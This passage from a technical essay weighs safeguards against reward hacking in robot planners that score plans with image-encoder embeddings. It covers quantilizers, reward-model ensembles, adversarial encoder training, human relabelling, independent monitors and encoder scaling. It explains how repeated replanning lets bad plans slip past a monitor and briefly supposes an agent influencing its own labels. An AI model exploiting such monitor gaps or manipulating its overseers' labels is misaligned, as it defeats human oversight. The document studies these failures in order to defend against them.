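When designers replace an encoder, they have to reset the thresholds as well as embed the goal again. Iranmanesh and Liu's robot had a threshold of 0.28, and the wrong objects scored up to 0.25. If a new encoder ranked everything in the same order but scored it 0.05 higher, some of the wrong objects would pass. Designers need labelled images to reset the threshold, and they also have to retrain the predictor and any adapter or critic that uses the embeddings. In LeCun's design, the critic's memory also contains state vectors from the old encoder, and rebuilding them requires the original sensor data.

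An encoder that keeps learning while the robot works causes the same trouble gradually. Byrnes asked how an immutable cost module could interpret representations that keep changing. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Leventov proposed updating the upper levels of the world model so slowly that they hardly change over any five-year period, which would give people time to adapt. The agent would then lose much of its ability to learn.

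### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

The simplest safeguard is to optimize less. Marklund and colleagues proved that limited optimization can be beneficial, and stopping early helped Tian and colleagues' planner on the Wall task. But Tian and colleagues found the best round by running the plans from every round in a simulator. Without some outside measure of success, a designer can't tell when to stop.

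*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes a rule that works without knowing where the peak is. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans people consider acceptable, such as plans resembling human demonstrations. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of drawing a plan directly from the base distribution. This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of.

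Suppose the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution, and the score ranks them correctly except for 1 plan in 100,000. That plan has a disastrous value of −1,000 but gets the highest score.

| Fraction q | Average value of the ordinary plans it picks | Chance of disaster | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.001% | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01% | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.03% | 1.93 |
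| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1% | 1.66 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1% | −6.7 |

The best setting here is near 3%, but finding it requires knowing how common and how bad the disasters are. A designer who doesn't know this can still use the bound to limit the risk to, say, ten times that of an ordinary demonstration.

The bound weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row. If an accident requires five specific decisions and the robot quantilizes each one separately with q = 10%, the accident can become up to 10⁵ times as likely as in the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but not if the robot replans after every action, because it is then choosing step by step again.

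The closest evidence for planners comes from CriticJEPA and LeWAM, which evaluate sampled actions and outperform earlier planners. Neither picks at random from the top fraction of those actions, so Taylor's guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

A quantilizer gives up plans that are very rare under its base distribution. This hardly matters for opening drawers, but in research or invention the useful plan may be one that no demonstration resembles. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but expects the obvious versions to severely impair an agent's ability to learn and to do research.

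### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Suppose five models score a real success between 0.68 and 0.72, with an average of 0.70. They score a false positive at 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.40, with an average of 0.81. An agent that maximizes the average chooses the false positive, but one that maximizes the lowest score chooses the real success, because its lowest score is 0.68 and the false positive's is 0.40. A less strict version subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average.

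*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both versions on language models, using a gold model in place of people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In best-of-n sampling, both versions practically eliminated overoptimization and improved the final gold score by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

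In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic. Their ensembles also reduced reward hacking, but some remained because all the models made the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when the models had been through separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed.

The ensemble that takes the least compute to build is several small networks on top of one frozen encoder. But if the encoder gives a failure and a success the same embedding, each network gives them the same score, so disagreement between the networks can't distinguish the two. Using several encoders with different training data and objectives is more promising, although they may still share weaknesses. For example, written words misled many of the 99 encoders that Westerhoff and colleagues tested. Predictors in an ensemble can also share errors when they learn from the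 same faulty data, as most of those in Tian and colleagues' ensemble probably did.

Pessimism also makes an agent avoid some good plans simply because they are new, since the models' outputs differ on unfamiliar states whether those states are good or bad. Running five large encoders takes about five times as much computing power as running one, which leaves less for search.

### Adversarially trained encoders

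Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. In each training step, the program looks for a small change to an image that moves its embedding as far as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that movement. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, minimize

max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original CLIP image encoder, f is the new one, and the maximum is over changes δ that alter each colour value by no more than a few brightness levels. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, systems built on the original encoder can use the new one without retraining. This also makes the upgrade problem smaller, though designers should still check their thresholds.

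The method is well suited to subtle tampering, such as Bhosikar and colleagues' altered goal images. It offers much less protection against a robot's physical actions. Opening the wrong drawer or holding up a poster changes thousands of pixels by dozens of levels each, far outside the range covered in training. Robustness also requires the encoder to ignore small differences, some of which matter, such as the half-pixel difference between a real grasp and a fake one.

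### New labels from the states the agent reaches

Optimization makes the objective's errors easier to find. A false positive that occurs in one out of a million ordinary images has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. Once an agent has learned to produce it in 30% of its attempts, ten recorded attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one example. A person can label those recordings, and the program can retrain the objective on the labels, perhaps by updating only a small network on top of the frozen encoder.

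In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human preferences and tested whether it mattered when the comparisons were collected. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Agents did better when people kept judging clips of their current behaviour.

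Correcting the objective with fresh labels conflicts with LeCun's reason for fixing the intrinsic cost, since an objective that people can correct can also drift. A compromise would put what the agent learns from people in the trainable critic, where LeCun's paper already places objectives inferred from expert demonstrations. Hard limits would stay fixed, so they would still need to be right.

The method fails if people can't see the error, as with the hand held in front of the camera. It also works only if the first few failures are tolerable, because somebody has to observe them before labelling them. Each correction may only expose the next false positive. If an objective has 50 distinct false positives and the agent finds them one at a time, people need 50 rounds of labelling. This is slow, because the agent has to wait for people before it optimizes further. An agent that understood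 the process well enough might also have a reason to influence the labels, although no robot in these experiments was nearly that capable.

### Monitors that don't share the encoder

Rocamonde and colleagues recommended independent monitoring for agents trained on CLIP rewards. An independent monitor must use different information than CLIP does, or at least process it differently. A switch on the middle drawer can detect whether that drawer is open, however CLIP scores the image, and a force sensor can detect whether the gripper is holding anything. Instruments could also measure several of the terms in LeCun's intrinsic cost, such as force overloads and dangerous temperatures. But planning with these measurements would require the world model to predict the instruments' readings, and the planner could then exploit errors in those predictions.

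Leventov's Altruism Controller is a less independent monitor. It examines the contributions of the agent's own cost terms, so if the encoder makes a harmful plan look kind, the controller has no unusual pattern to detect.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of bad plans. If the planner replaces each rejected plan with another and tries 50 bad ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%. The monitor has in effect become another part of the objective. Stopping the robot and calling a person avoids this, but then someone has to respond to every false alarm. At 1,000 tasks a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that means ten unnecessary stops a day.

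The monitor can also act too late. A drawer switch detects a mistake only after the wrong drawer has opened, which is acceptable because the drawer can be closed again, but detecting a dropped glass after it breaks is useless. Limits that don't depend on detection, such as a weak motor or a locked door, still work when a monitor would be too late, but they also rule out useful tasks that need strength or access.

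### Enlarging the encoder along with the agent

If each of these safeguards costs some capability, it would be attractive to enlarge the encoder whenever the agent gets stronger and skip the rest. In the earlier count of false positives, the risk stayed constant only if their frequency ε fell as fast as the number of candidates n grew. Suppose ε shrinks as a power of the encoder's parameter count N:

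ε = c · N^(−a)

A search k times as large then needs an encoder k^(1/a) times as large. The table shows the encoder size needed when the search grows a hundredfold, starting from an encoder with a billion parameters.

| Exponent a | Growth of the encoder | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 100 billion |
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 10 trillion |
| 0.25 | 100 million times | 100 quadrillion |

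With a = 0.5, moving from DINOv2's largest model (1.1 billion parameters) to DINOv3's (7 billion) would offset only a 2.5-fold increase in search. A planner can exceed that by running for a few more seconds. Nobody has measured the exponent a for an embedding-based objective, and it probably differs between kinds of error. Zimmerli and colleagues found that accidental errors become clearly less common as encoders grow. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable trend for errors caused by misleading written words. That corresponds to an exponent of about zero, in which case no amount of encoder growth would offset a larger search.

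Failures that look identical to success add a constant that doesn't depend on N. If one state in 10 million is such a failure, an agent with an acceptable risk of 1% can consider at most 100,000 random candidates, however large its encoder. Better sensors can reduce the constant, while a robot with more ways to affect the scene may increase it.

A more cautious designer could use the measured error rate to limit how many candidates the agent searches. If people check 3,000 random states and find no false positives, they can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate ε is below about 1 in 1,000. If the designer accepts a 1% risk of a false positive among the candidates, the agent can then search only ten. To search the 9,000 plans that Tian and colleagues' planner considered by default, the designer would need about 2.7 million states with no false positives. People would have to inspect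 only the states that score as high as a real success, and a simulator can check those automatically. Collecting 2.7 million states on a physical robot would be a large project, and the designer would have to repeat it after giving the robot a better hand.
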